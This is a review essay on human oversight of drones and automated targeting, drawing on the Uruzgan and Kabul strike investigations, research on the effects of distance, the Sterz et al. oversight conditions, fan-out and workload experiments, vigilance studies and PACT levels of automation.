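On 21 February 2010, an American special forces team was operating in Uruzgan province while a Predator crew watched three vehicles in the area. The team's commander believed the vehicles carried insurgents moving to attack from the flank. Helicopters fired on the convoy, which carried more than 30 civilians. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12.

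Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, credited the commander with patiently letting the situation develop for several hours. But the commander did not know who was in the vehicles or where they were likely to go, and he depended on others to tell him. McHale found that the Predator crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. The command posts above the commander had also failed to give him evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not hostile.

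Some of that information was visible in the video. Analysts in Florida, watching the same pictures as the crew in Nevada, reported at least one child. The transcript shows the crew doubting the report and complaining that the analysts were too quick to call out children. The description that reached troops on the ground referred to adolescents instead of children. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the attack stopped when a helicopter crew noticed brightly coloured clothing. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* recounts that the special operations headquarters still refused at first to report that civilians had probably died, although the Predator's video showed women and children at the scene.

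Before the Uruzgan strike, analysts watching the same video as the crew interpreted it more accurately. Their interpretation did not prevent the attack because the crew relayed a weaker version of it to the commander. *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident on Feb. 21, 2010* (2010) attributes the fault more widely, citing problems of communication, experience and decision-making on the ground as well as in the air.

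#### Kabul, 2021

The Kabul strike came near the end of the American evacuation from the city's airport, three days after an attack there killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, whose command was responsible for the strike, told reporters that his people had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before it, some of them conflicting (U.S. Central Command, 2021). One recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla.

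On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the Americans linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52, and its occupants collected a bag from a man there. The drones followed the car for eight hours. According to Mahshie (2021), in *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, the strike cell in Qatar directing the drones made a series of assumptions.

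They watched men pick up passengers, visit offices and carry bags and jugs. At about the time the men unloaded the car, intelligence arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies, which seemed to fit. In the afternoon the men loaded the car again, and the people watching judged the cargo to be explosives. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* quotes military documents that base one such judgment on "the careful handling and size of the material".

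At 4:51 the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. The cell believed no civilians were nearby and saw a chance to strike while the car was stopped. The missile hit two minutes later. A large fireball followed, which the cell took for exploding bombs. Investigators later thought a propane tank behind the car had most likely caught fire.

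The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The cell had watched him visit the organisation's office, among other places. The strike killed him, two other men and seven children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, then reconstructed the day of the strike and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. His published findings, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), fit on one page because the full report is classified. He found no violation of law and blamed execution errors combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Once you perceive someone as suspicious, he told reporters, "every activity they take thereafter you start seeing it through that lens", according to The Hill's *Pentagon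 review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*.

Said reviewed the video and found a child near the car two minutes before the launch. CBS News reported that nobody had noticed the child at the time, and Said stressed that even a trained analyst would not have found it obvious. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) reports that the drones also never picked up the Corolla that the intelligence probably referred to.

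This looks much like the lower rows of the table. The white Corolla was weak evidence, since it was the most common car on Afghan roads, and the visit to the suspect compound was better evidence. After that, the cell interpreted almost everything it saw in light of its suspicion. Handling a package carefully suggests a bomb only if you already suspect the person carrying it. The six aircraft gave the cell more angles on the car but not a second source. McKenzie said that the cell had cross-checked the video against all the available intelligence, but the cell had already used that intelligence to interpret the video, so agreement between the two was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

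McKenzie also gave two accounts of the time available. He insisted that "this was not a rushed strike", but a few minutes later he said "extreme time pressure" had left no chance to study the target's pattern of life, the daily routine analysts use to confirm who someone is. Both accounts are plausible. Eight hours is a long time to watch a car, but it may not be enough to identify the driver, and a camera is a poor tool for doing so. Journalists in Kabul found out quickly because they could ask people in person.

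An operator who lacks context also tends to assume a threat. Danielson et al. (2024) found in five studies that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, which makes them less concerned about collateral damage. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that the people involved in the Kabul strike had been primed to look for a car bomb and had less time than usual to judge.

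Said recommended adding a devil's advocate to the strike team. That might well have helped at Uruzgan, where the evidence was available but the crew found reasons to discount it. It would have helped less at Kabul, because a sceptic watching the same video would not have known where Ahmadi worked without calling someone who knew the neighbourhood.

These two notorious failures show that long observation does not supply context by itself. We can't infer from them how often video prevents a mistake, and the military rarely publishes anything about the other strikes. Zenko estimated that the United States had carried out 350 to 400 similar strikes in Pakistan for which the public has no documentary evidence.

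### Distance and feeling

Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge, who commanded British forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, feared that distance would break remote operators' "emotional connectivity" with the battlefield. If he was right, an operator could have all the evidence on Taylor's list and still approve too easily, because the people on the screen would not seem quite real.

In the best-known experimental test, Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues told students that they were testing a machine for killing insects. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the procedure. Each of 317 undergraduates received ten ladybirds in clear plastic capsules and had to send between two and ten of them along a conveyor belt into a grinder. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it over a video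 link. The machine was a convincing fake, and no ladybirds died.

Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than students on the video link. Among the remote students, believing the machine was nearby rather than across the country made little difference. Rutchick and his colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. Participants who killed more insects also reported fewer negative emotions about it, according to the university's account of the work, CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017).

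It is hard to know how far this applies to drone crews. The students had no military orders, no enemy and no comrades to protect, and they had been told to kill some of the insects. The study measured willingness to kill, whereas a drone operator's main task before a strike is to judge whether the target is legitimate. A student saw a ladybird for a few moments, while a crew may watch a man for days and see him with his family. If remoteness is mostly psychological, such watching could reduce it.

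Research on drone crews' mental health suggests that many are affected emotionally. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and reported in 2014 that 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That was below the 10% to 18% they cited for military personnel returning from deployment, but well above the rate in drone operators' medical records, which was under 1%. The survey rate may be higher than the rate in the records because operators hide their symptoms from military doctors, or because a questionnaire counts people whom a doctor would not diagnose.

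In a 2013 study, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used medical records to compare 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After they adjusted for differences such as age and past deployments, the two groups had similar rates of mental health problems. One drone pilot said the work felt much like flying a fast jet and that he disliked the phrase "Play Station Mentality", according to Mind Matters' *Will killer drones make killing easier?* (2018).

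These figures make it hard to believe that drone crews are generally detached. But they don't settle Burridge's question. Distress may come from night shifts and long hours as well as from killing, and someone can feel terrible about a strike afterwards without having been more careful beforehand.

The Kabul strike also suggests that emotional connection can make judgment worse. The cell knew that 13 Americans had died at the airport three days earlier and believed that more were about to die. Its members seem to have felt strongly connected to the people at the airport gates, and that can't have made it easier to see an aid worker's car as harmless. Burridge's worry is reasonable, but neither investigation blamed indifference, and both found that the people involved sincerely believed they were stopping an attack.

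### General conditions for effective oversight

Taylor focused on one kind of operator. Sterz and colleagues, a German group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, wanted to define effective human oversight of any risky AI system. They saw reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and worked out what a person needs to do that.

They arrived at four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or the effects it has. The second is epistemic access, knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. The third is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which requires a clear head and sustained attention. The fourth is fitting intentions, wanting to do the job properly.

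Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible, which they distinguish from legal responsibility. Effective oversight is then moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, an operator who sees only a label lacks epistemic access, and so is neither an effective check on the software nor morally responsible for wrong approvals. An armed force that puts a person in that position gains little more than a record of who approved each decision.

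Most of Taylor's list fits into this scheme. Independent evidence, the rules of engagement and tactical knowledge belong to epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues extend epistemic access to social and cultural knowledge where the risks depend on it. Time affects both knowledge and power, because an operator with a few seconds can't learn much, and one with a split second may not reach the button. Practised judgment supports all four conditions.

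The power to refuse is causal power, but Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the outcome, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A drone crew can face a subtler pseudo-option. *Interview of Air Marshall Greg Bagwell*, Drone Wars UK's interview with a former senior Royal Air Force commander, includes a story from the memoir of Matt Martin, an American mission commander. In 2006 a British pilot flying an American Predator over Afghanistan hesitated to carry out a strike, apparently because of British rules of engagement. Martin sent an American crew to the ground control station to take over. They fired and, by Martin's account, killed four hostile fighters.

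Bagwell pointed out that nobody could have lifted a British pilot out of the cockpit of an American jet. A remote operator is much easier to replace. The British pilot who refused kept control of his own conduct, which matters morally, but he did not stop the strike. There may be good reasons to let a commander replace a crew, particularly when two countries have different rules, but an operator's right to refuse is a safeguard only if the refusal makes someone reconsider the target.

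Accountability is more complicated than Taylor's list implies. Sterz and colleagues expect people who must explain their decisions to pay more attention, but they also expect some to stop overruling the machine if they must write a report on each override and might struggle to justify it. An operator who must explain refusals but not approvals will probably approve more. Requiring a short reason for both would at least remove that incentive.

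The aftermath of the two strikes offers little evidence on whether accountability makes people more careful. After Uruzgan, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. The Los Angeles Times noted that a letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career. After Kabul, McKenzie said he was fully responsible, but a spokesman for the U.S. Department of Defense did not expect anyone to be held personally accountable. Nobody appears to have measured whether crews behaved differently afterward.

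The two approaches disagree about what the person is for. Sterz and colleagues would count an operator as effective for noticing a malfunction and pressing stop, even if they added no knowledge of their own. They treat independent thinking as one of 16 factors that can help or hinder. Taylor treats it as close to the operator's whole purpose. The arithmetic supports him where the decision is whether to approve a target, because an operator who shares all the recogniser's errors can't improve on it, however alert, well-meaning and unhurried they are. But Taylor's list assumes an operator who is awake and motivated. Sterz and colleagues illustrate lost self-control with almost exactly the drone supervisor's job, in which a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles finds the work so dull that their mind wanders.

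A technique called conformal prediction can divide the work so that people are more likely to contribute. The software gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. The machine proceeds alone if the set has one label, and a person chooses if it has several, such as "rocket launcher" and "pipe lorry". In some tasks, people restricted to such a set made more accurate decisions. The operator would spend less time confirming easy cases and more on those where outside knowledge might determine the right label. However, the guarantee holds only on average and for data like those used to calibrate the software, and an enemy has good reason to make the data different. If the set contained only a wrong label, the machine would act on it without asking anyone, so an armed force would still need a person to approve the single-label cases.

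*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) looks more closely than earlier work at the job itself, combining workshops where participants helped design oversight interfaces with research on what makes work satisfying. Its recommendations broadly match the four conditions and turn them into guidance for interface designers. Designers can't stop someone with bad intentions from doing the job badly, but they can make the work more motivating, and people who see their contribution as meaningful may be more likely to want to do it well. By that standard, a job that consists of approving thirty correct labels in a row is badly designed.

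Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of supervision as a matter of degree. They don't specify how much knowledge, power or attention is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions program need different kinds of supervision. Some critics they cite want evidence that people can oversee a particular system before anyone relies on them to do it. For target approvals, a trial could provide that evidence by mixing known false labels into a realistic mission and counting how many false labels and how many valid targets the operators reject.

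## How many aircraft one operator can supervise: models and experiments, 2001 to 2013

Careful checking takes time, so it limits how many aircraft one person can supervise. In the early 2000s, armed forces wanted to raise that number. Three people directly controlled each Predator. In a report for Boeing, Mitchell and colleagues at MIT described the goal as inverting this ratio, so that one operator would supervise several aircraft. That would cut costs and let a commander send up a larger fleet.

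One air traffic controller can handle many aircraft because each has a pilot to fly it, which leaves the controller to plan routes and keep aircraft apart. If software did the pilot's part, one operator might supervise many UAVs in the same way. US Navy personnel had already managed up to 12 Tomahawk cruise missiles in a simulation, redirecting them to new targets in flight. The MIT team expected a lower limit for UAVs because they do a wider range of jobs than missiles and usually need more help with flying and navigation. Several of the early experiments used four UAVs.

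Even one aircraft could overload a crew. In 1999 a Predator had an accident in Bosnia after ice formed on it. Mitchell and colleagues blamed the extra work the ice gave the crew, who responded too late, and thought automatic flight control would have prevented the accident. Bainbridge might have been less sure, because an autopilot can also hide the effects of ice until it has no more power to add.

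### Fan-out

Fan-out is the usual estimate of how many vehicles one person can operate at once. Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and others developed it for ground robots, in work published from 2001 onwards. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably with no attention from the operator, and interaction time, which is how long the operator takes, on average, to restore acceptable performance.

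Suppose each aircraft can go 90 seconds without attention and each interaction takes 15 seconds. Once the operator has dealt with the first aircraft, it won't need them again for 90 seconds. That is long enough to deal with six others, so the operator can manage seven in all:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 90 / 15 + 1 = 7

In the 15 seconds, the operator has to choose an aircraft, remember what it was doing, work out what it should do next and give the command. Remembering can take a while if the previous aircraft had a very different problem. Neglect time can be hard to measure. A failed camera ends it at once, but an aircraft with a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope drifts off its route so gradually that the operator may not notice when the error becomes unacceptable.

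Seven aircraft would take up all of the operator's time, since seven interactions of 15 seconds fill the whole 105-second cycle. The aircraft would also have to ask for help in turn. In practice two or three will sometimes need it together. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages (strictly, if both follow exponential distributions), standard queueing theory gives these results:

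| Aircraft | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator turns to an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 53% | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 64% | 12 seconds |
| 7 | 81% | 24 seconds |
| 10 | 96% | 52 seconds |

Researchers call the middle column operator utilisation. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that put the acceptable maximum at about 70%, because people's performance suffers when they work at full capacity for long. Under that limit, the operator in this example could supervise five aircraft, two fewer than the formula allows.

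### Waiting

Mitchell and colleagues added waiting to the formula. An aircraft may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. (It waits a third time while the operator works on its problem, but interaction time already includes that.) Adding the first two kinds of waiting to the interaction time gives a lower figure. If they come to 30 seconds, then:

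fan-out = 90 / (15 + 30) + 1 = 3

So half a minute of waiting cuts the fleet from seven aircraft to three. The lower number is better read as a penalty for waiting than as a literal count. The formula treats each second of waiting as a second of the operator's attention, but the operator can work on one aircraft while another waits. Waiting also depends on the size of the fleet, as the table shows, so a waiting time measured with seven aircraft won't hold for three. The correction is still worth making because it includes the time an aircraft waits while the operator sits idle, unaware of the problem, which queueing theory leaves out.

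Some waits also matter more than others. An aircraft with two spare minutes in its schedule can circle for one minute without consequence, but once the spare time is gone, a few more seconds can make it miss its target.

### What the formula rewards

Neither version of the formula measures how good the operator's decisions are, so a careless operator can score far higher than a careful one. If neglect time stays at 90 seconds, an operator who approves every alert within three seconds has a fan-out of 31, while one who spends 45 seconds asking troops on the ground about each vehicle has a fan-out of three.

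The formula requires "acceptable" performance, which a designer could in principle define to include correct decisions. But after a wrong approval, the aircraft carries on as planned without drifting off course or signaling for help, so the mistake may not be discovered until long after the strike. A fan-out figure for a system that proposes targets therefore means very little without the operator's error rate at that pace.

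### Consent and exception with up to four aircraft

Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper published an early experiment on the problem in 2002. Operators supervised one, two or four simulated UAVs using manual control, management by consent or management by exception. According to a summary by Mitchell and colleagues, performance under manual control fell sharply as the number of aircraft rose. Management by consent gave the best performance and the highest situation awareness, though operators didn't always rate their workload as lower.

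A later study by Ruff and other colleagues complicated this result. It compared consent with exception for two and four UAVs and found no significant difference in performance or workload between the two methods. Operators had a higher workload and performed worse with four aircraft than with two. The researchers then kept the fleet at four and varied how long operators had to overrule the software. Shorter limits raised workload and lowered performance, but consent and exception still produced similar results.

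Operators using management by exception usually carried out the software's announced action themselves before the time ran out, instead of letting the software do it as the designers intended. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that the operators either distrusted the recommendations or weren't evaluating them properly. Because people in both conditions were acting on the recommendations by hand, the study provides little evidence about operators who let the software go ahead. It does suggest that the level of automation people use may differ from the level specified.

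### Four aircraft at MIT

The MIT team's own experiment was unusually detailed but had only twelve participants, nine of them serving officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated UAVs sent to destroy air defence targets. The aircraft flew themselves, while the operators watched their progress, rerouted them when plans changed and answered a commander's questions by text message. The simulation ran about four times faster than real life, so a mission of several hours fitted into 30 minutes.

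After at least an hour and a half of training, each person completed one session with seven unexpected changes, such as a new threat or a cancelled target, and one with 13. Three people used each of four kinds of decision support:

| Version | Level of automation | What the operator had |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | The schedule as a table of text |
| Passive | 2 | The same schedule as a coloured timeline |
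| Active | 4 | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for postponing targets |
| Super active | 6 | The timeline, with software that armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it, usually with up to 30 seconds' notice |

The four groups scored about equally in the easier session, but in the harder one the group with the active version scored worst, significantly below the group with the super active version. This surprised the researchers because several studies had found that a collaborative, intermediate level of automation worked best.

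The suggestions about postponing targets caused the trouble. Operators could ask headquarters to move a deadline, and the chance of approval was 1 − e^(−t/450), where t was the number of seconds left. A request made 15 minutes ahead had an 86% chance of success, and one made a minute ahead had only 12%. Operators didn't know the formula, but they had learned in training that early requests were more likely to succeed. They still kept asking until the last moment while other aircraft waited. The software warned them about busy periods far ahead, which seems to have led them to try to perfect the whole schedule. People with the plain table couldn't easily see those busy periods, so they dealt with problems as they arose and did better than expected.

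The timeline also drew attention away from the map on the next screen. Many people with the passive and active versions watched the timeline almost exclusively, and they flew aircraft straight through marked threats or tried to fire when the aircraft was circling the wrong target. The text table, apparently a worse display, made people keep comparing its times with a clock beside the map, so they developed a regular scan between the screens, much as pilots learn to do.

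#### Where the time went

Most of the waiting (63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one) happened because operators had not noticed that an aircraft needed them. Queues accounted for only 5% and 11%. More automation tended to shorten the time operators spent solving problems, but did not reliably shorten the time they took to notice them.

Unnoticed waiting also had a strong negative correlation with the mission score (−0.89, compared with −0.59 for queues). Part of this correlation comes from how the researchers calculated the two measures, because they added 30 seconds of waiting for every missed target, and missed targets also lowered the score.

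Mitchell and colleagues concluded that there will be a clear limit to how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles become, because the person has to stay aware of events. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of aircraft. Also, none of the participants was an expert with the system, and the researchers thought more training might especially reduce the time vehicles spent waiting unnoticed.

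The evidence on mistaken strikes is weaker still. Sometimes a message cancelled a target shortly before an aircraft was due to attack it. Operators let the attack go ahead eight times, once in the easier session and seven times in the harder one. In the harder session, the manual version had the most of these errors, followed by the super active version. With so few errors, the differences between versions were far from statistically significant. The results are consistent with the worry that management by exception makes people complacent, but provide little support for it.

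#### What overload looked like

Some operators became overwhelmed during the harder session. One became confused about where to send his second aircraft, tried several wrong routes and then gave up on that aircraft, which circled for more than seven minutes and missed its last three targets. He kept the others close to their plans. Another operator tried to keep all four aircraft going. He left two circling for minutes at a time, sent one through a threat area and missed targets with the others. He performed much better once he stopped trying to hit targets with one aircraft.

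Both men had, in effect, cut their fleets to three aircraft. If operators are likely to do this under pressure, it would be safer to decide beforehand which aircraft they can abandon and what that aircraft should do when the operator stops responding.

### Predicting the effect of a new design

Averages such as neglect time can't show how an operator chooses between several aircraft or how that choice changes as a deadline approaches. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, replaced the averages with probabilities taken from recordings of people at work. Their model has four parts:

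- what a vehicle does while the operator is attending to it
- what it does while the operator neglects it
- how long the operator takes to move on to another vehicle
- which vehicle the operator picks

They tested the model with 64 people, each of whom directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles. The vehicles had eight minutes to collect objects from a building before it blew up. To pick up an object, the operator had to find an American city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a camera picture. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles still inside at the end.

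Sixteen people had no special help. Another 16 had software that suggested two possible cities and was right 70% to 75% of the time. A third group had vehicles that chose their own destinations unless the operator objected within 15 seconds, and the last group had both aids.

People collected more objects but also lost more vehicles as the team grew from two vehicles to six. With eight, they collected no more than with six. The best team size therefore depends on what a vehicle is worth. A lost vehicle counted no more than a missed object in the scoring, and a small team might have scored higher than a larger one if each vehicle had been worth ten objects. Only the group with both aids collected significantly more objects than the group with neither.

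Crandall and colleagues built their model from recordings of the group that had no aid. They then edited those recordings to reflect the changes an aid should make, such as cutting about five seconds from the time needed to find a city, and ran 5,000 simulated missions. Nearly all the predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the other groups' actual results. A designer could use such a model to compare several aids before building any of them. The test was fairly easy to pass, though, because intervals based on 16 people are wide, and the researchers had also adjusted the predictions to remove errors they had already found in the basic model.

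In its clearest error, the model predicted that self-directing vehicles would reduce losses in two-vehicle teams, but losses rose slightly. Crandall and colleagues suggested, but could not show, that people trusted the vehicles too much. The model could not have included that trust because it was built from data on people who had no such automation.

Ruff and Calhoun (2013) describe another case in which people worked differently once the automation changed, in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, a report on several years of experiments for the US Air Force. In one experiment, people planned routes for either one or three UAVs at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high because they knew the software made mistakes and spent time checking its routes. A designer who expected automation to shorten interaction time would have overestimated fan-out.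 On Taylor's view of the operator's role, however, this checking may have been the most useful part of the job.

Another of these experiments gave people two linked tasks, dividing jobs among the aircraft and then planning their routes. People completed both tasks faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A follow-up with a heavier workload suggested the same. Automating one task can therefore slow people down on another, even if the other task stays the same. Ruff and Calhoun think people with mixed levels sometimes lost track of what the software was doing for them.

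Saving time can also lead to worse decisions. Operators made better decisions about where to point a second aircraft's camera when the display took several seconds to "fly" there from the first camera's view than when it switched instantly. The formula counts those seconds only as lost time.

Crandall and colleagues still assume in their model that the vehicles have independent tasks and that the operator deals with them one at a time. Both assumptions fail when an operator gives one order to a whole group. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a field exercise in which commanders did this with more than 100 vehicles. In such cases, the number of vehicles is a poorer measure of the operator's work than the number of separate decisions the group sends back to the operator.

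### Too little to do

An operator can also have too little to do. If each of four aircraft needs 15 seconds of help every half hour, the operator is busy for about 3% of the shift. The basic formula gives a fan-out of around 120 for such aircraft, but it doesn't account for the difficulty of staying alert during long idle periods, a problem Mackworth studied in radar watchkeeping.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. Software scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly, and the system needed human input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time, and they found it harder to stay focused on the task as the hours passed.

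The best performer spent most of the session attending either to the task alone or to the task and something else, as a supervisor is supposed to. But the second-best scored only 1% lower and was distracted for almost a third of the time. He checked the system periodically and paid just enough attention to help when needed. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

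Mastracchio and colleagues concluded that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. Since operators can't be expected to watch a quiet screen closely for four hours, it would make sense to teach them a good rhythm for switching instead of telling them to concentrate. Whether switching is safe depends on how quickly problems need a response. If an operator glances at the screens every five minutes and problems arise silently at random moments, a problem goes unnoticed for two and a half minutes on average, and the operator has only a one in five chance of seeing it within the first minute. That may be fine for adjusting a search pattern, but it would be far too slow when the operator has only 30 seconds to veto an action.

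*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) describes a related experiment in which each participant completed two four-hour sessions, one with alerts to draw their attention back to the task and one without. The results suggested that alerts help people who are distracted for much of the time but may not suit those who can sustain their attention. Using the same alert setting for every operator could therefore make some of the best operators perform worse.

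Giving operators more aircraft to relieve boredom would raise their average workload but wouldn't spread the work evenly. Bad weather or a jammed data link can affect a whole fleet at once, so an operator with 20 quiet aircraft might have nothing to do for an hour and then face 20 problems together. The 70% rule wouldn't prevent this overload, because the operator's average workload over the shift would still be well below the limit.

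The best remedy for the vigilance decrement depends partly on its cause. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrast two explanations. Peter Hancock blames laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Real workstations need not copy those displays, so if he is right, a better interface could solve much of the problem. Joel Warm and his colleagues think automation itself makes a loss of vigilance more likely by turning operators into monitors, however good the display is. In that case, designers will have to leave operators some real work, even where software could do it. Endsley and Kiris's finding that people stayed more aware when they kept a part in the decision fits Warm's view a little better.

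### The NATO demonstrations

By 2012 several countries had built working systems for supervising more than one vehicle. The NATO research group HFM-170 coordinated many of them, and eight countries eventually agreed on 15 demonstrations (Draper, 2012). The group brought 13 demonstrators together at a workshop in Prague in May 2012. Some were laboratory studies, and others had already been in field trials.

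Hendrik-Jan van Veen, a Dutch defence researcher, evaluated the workshop in NATO's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems Methodologies and Human-Robot Interface Technologies* (2012). He sorted the systems by when and on what basis their designers had divided the work between person and machine. Many gave some types of task to the operator and others to the software. In three systems, the division could change during a mission depending on how much the operator could take on. Two American systems let the operator take control when they had time or felt it necessary. The third, a German system, estimated the operator's workload and reassigned tasks accordingly.

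Van Veen found that the teams had given limited systematic attention to why they divided the work as they did. He called for models that would help designers, and operators during a mission, choose a division that suited needs such as cost, performance and reliability. Fan-out estimates how many vehicles a person can handle once someone has decided what the person will do for each one, so it can't help with that choice.

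He also expected the distinction between uninhabited vehicles and other automated systems to fade, and wanted designers to aim for flexible, trustworthy automation under the user's authority. But all 13 systems dealt with positioning vehicles or observing things. Van Veen pointed out that researchers still needed to study what happens when supervised vehicles use weapons or designate targets.

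## Sharing authority and showing the machine's reasons, 2000 to today

In three of the systems demonstrated in Prague, the division of work between operator and software could change during a mission. This is attractive because no fixed division suits a whole patrol. An operator with nothing else to do can approve every change of route, but with two alerts waiting, the same operator might want the software to change the route without approval. Designers have to decide who may change the division and how much of the software's reasoning the operator can see.

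### Who changes the level

One well-known scheme came from the Cognitive Cockpit, a British Ministry of Defence project on computer assistance for fast-jet pilots. Around 2000, Taylor and his colleagues devised Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), which has six levels:

| PACT level | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing | Everything |
| 1. At call | Advise if asked | Asks, decides and acts |
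| 2. Advisory | Advise without being asked | Decides and acts |
| 3. In support | Advise, and act if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4. Direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes the action | Revokes it if necessary |
| 5. Automatic | Act alone | Can only interrupt |

Level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception. The pilot can set a different level for each task, and together the settings form a kind of contract about what the computer may do. The operator with four patrol aircraft might put fuel management at level 5, search patterns at level 4 and possible targets at level 3. When the operator is busy, the software could then route an aircraft around a storm without gaining the authority to attack anything.

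QinetiQ, a British defence research company, used PACT in flight trials at Boscombe Down in about 2007. A Royal Air Force test pilot flew a Tornado fighter while directing four UAVs. One was a converted airliner standing in for a combat drone, and the other three were simulated on hardware in the back of the airliner. According to The Engineer's *Flight plan*, all four appeared on the pilot's screens as separate aircraft, and he did not know which was real. He could, for example, order them to check an area and report anything of interest. The UAVs organised the search among themselves and sent back pictures. The pilot then ranked the simulated targets and authorised the attacks.

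The pilot, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, said that managing the UAVs was "no more difficult a demand than operating a sensor like a targeting pod", according to Flight International's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial*. This is encouraging, but it is one test pilot's opinion. The trials were mainly meant to show whether directing the UAVs would distract him from flying. A low workload is poor evidence that he would have rejected a wrong target, since approving targets uncritically is also easy.

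QinetiQ has since carried out the UK's first flight trial teaming a crewed jet with an autonomous jet drone. In 2025, Janes reported that QinetiQ and BAE Systems had used simulation to test controlling UAVs from a Typhoon fighter and expected real-world tests in 2026.

Researchers call automation adaptable if the operator changes its level and adaptive if the machine does. The Cognitive Cockpit researchers were interested in both. Adaptive automation is useful in a fast jet because a disoriented or unconscious pilot can't ask for help. The researchers considered a "safety net" that would detect when a pilot was in this state and fly the aircraft until the pilot recovered.

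A drone operator at a desk rarely needs rescuing in that way, and the machine has to infer something subtler, which is how busy the operator is. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, planned to do this for one person supervising about a dozen small UAVs guarding a simulated air base. Their software would recognise four levels of workload:

- the operator has sent no commands recently
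- the operator has sent at least one command in the last few minutes
- there has been one alarm in the last few minutes
- there have been several alarms

The interface would leave more of the communicating to the operator in quiet periods, partly to prevent boredom, and take on more of it in an emergency. The measure is easy to collect and needs no sensors on the operator's body, but it counts events without capturing how much thought each one takes. An operator weighing one difficult target would score lower than one who dismissed several false alarms at a glance.

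Some evidence also suggests that people do better when they choose when a handoff happens. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do four computer tasks at once. A model of the aviator's workload determined when automation should help. In some sessions the help started automatically, and in others it started only when the aviator chose. Each aviator completed four sessions, covering both kinds of handoff with and without a display of the automation's state and reasons.

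Voluntary handoffs preserved the aviators' understanding of the situation much better. The effect was very large (η² = 0.58, meaning that the type of handoff accounted for roughly 58% of the variation in scores). Aviators also trusted the automation more after voluntary handoffs and spent less time checking a task it was already doing. Vogl and colleagues count the reduced checking as an improvement, because excessive checking takes attention from other tasks. It would be less desirable if the automated task were recognising targets and the software had just made a mistake.

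These results fit the older finding that people stay more aware when they take part in the decision. They support using adaptable automation for ordinary supervision and keeping automatic takeover for cases where the operator can't respond. But adaptable automation also adds work when the operator has the least time, because they have to notice the need for help, choose a level of automation and set it.

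### Calling a play

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman based their approach on how people delegate to each other. A manager describes a job in as much detail as it needs and leaves the rest to the assistant, without first choosing a level of autonomy from one to ten. This works only if both understand the job in the same way, so the software needs a model that breaks the task into smaller tasks as the operator would.

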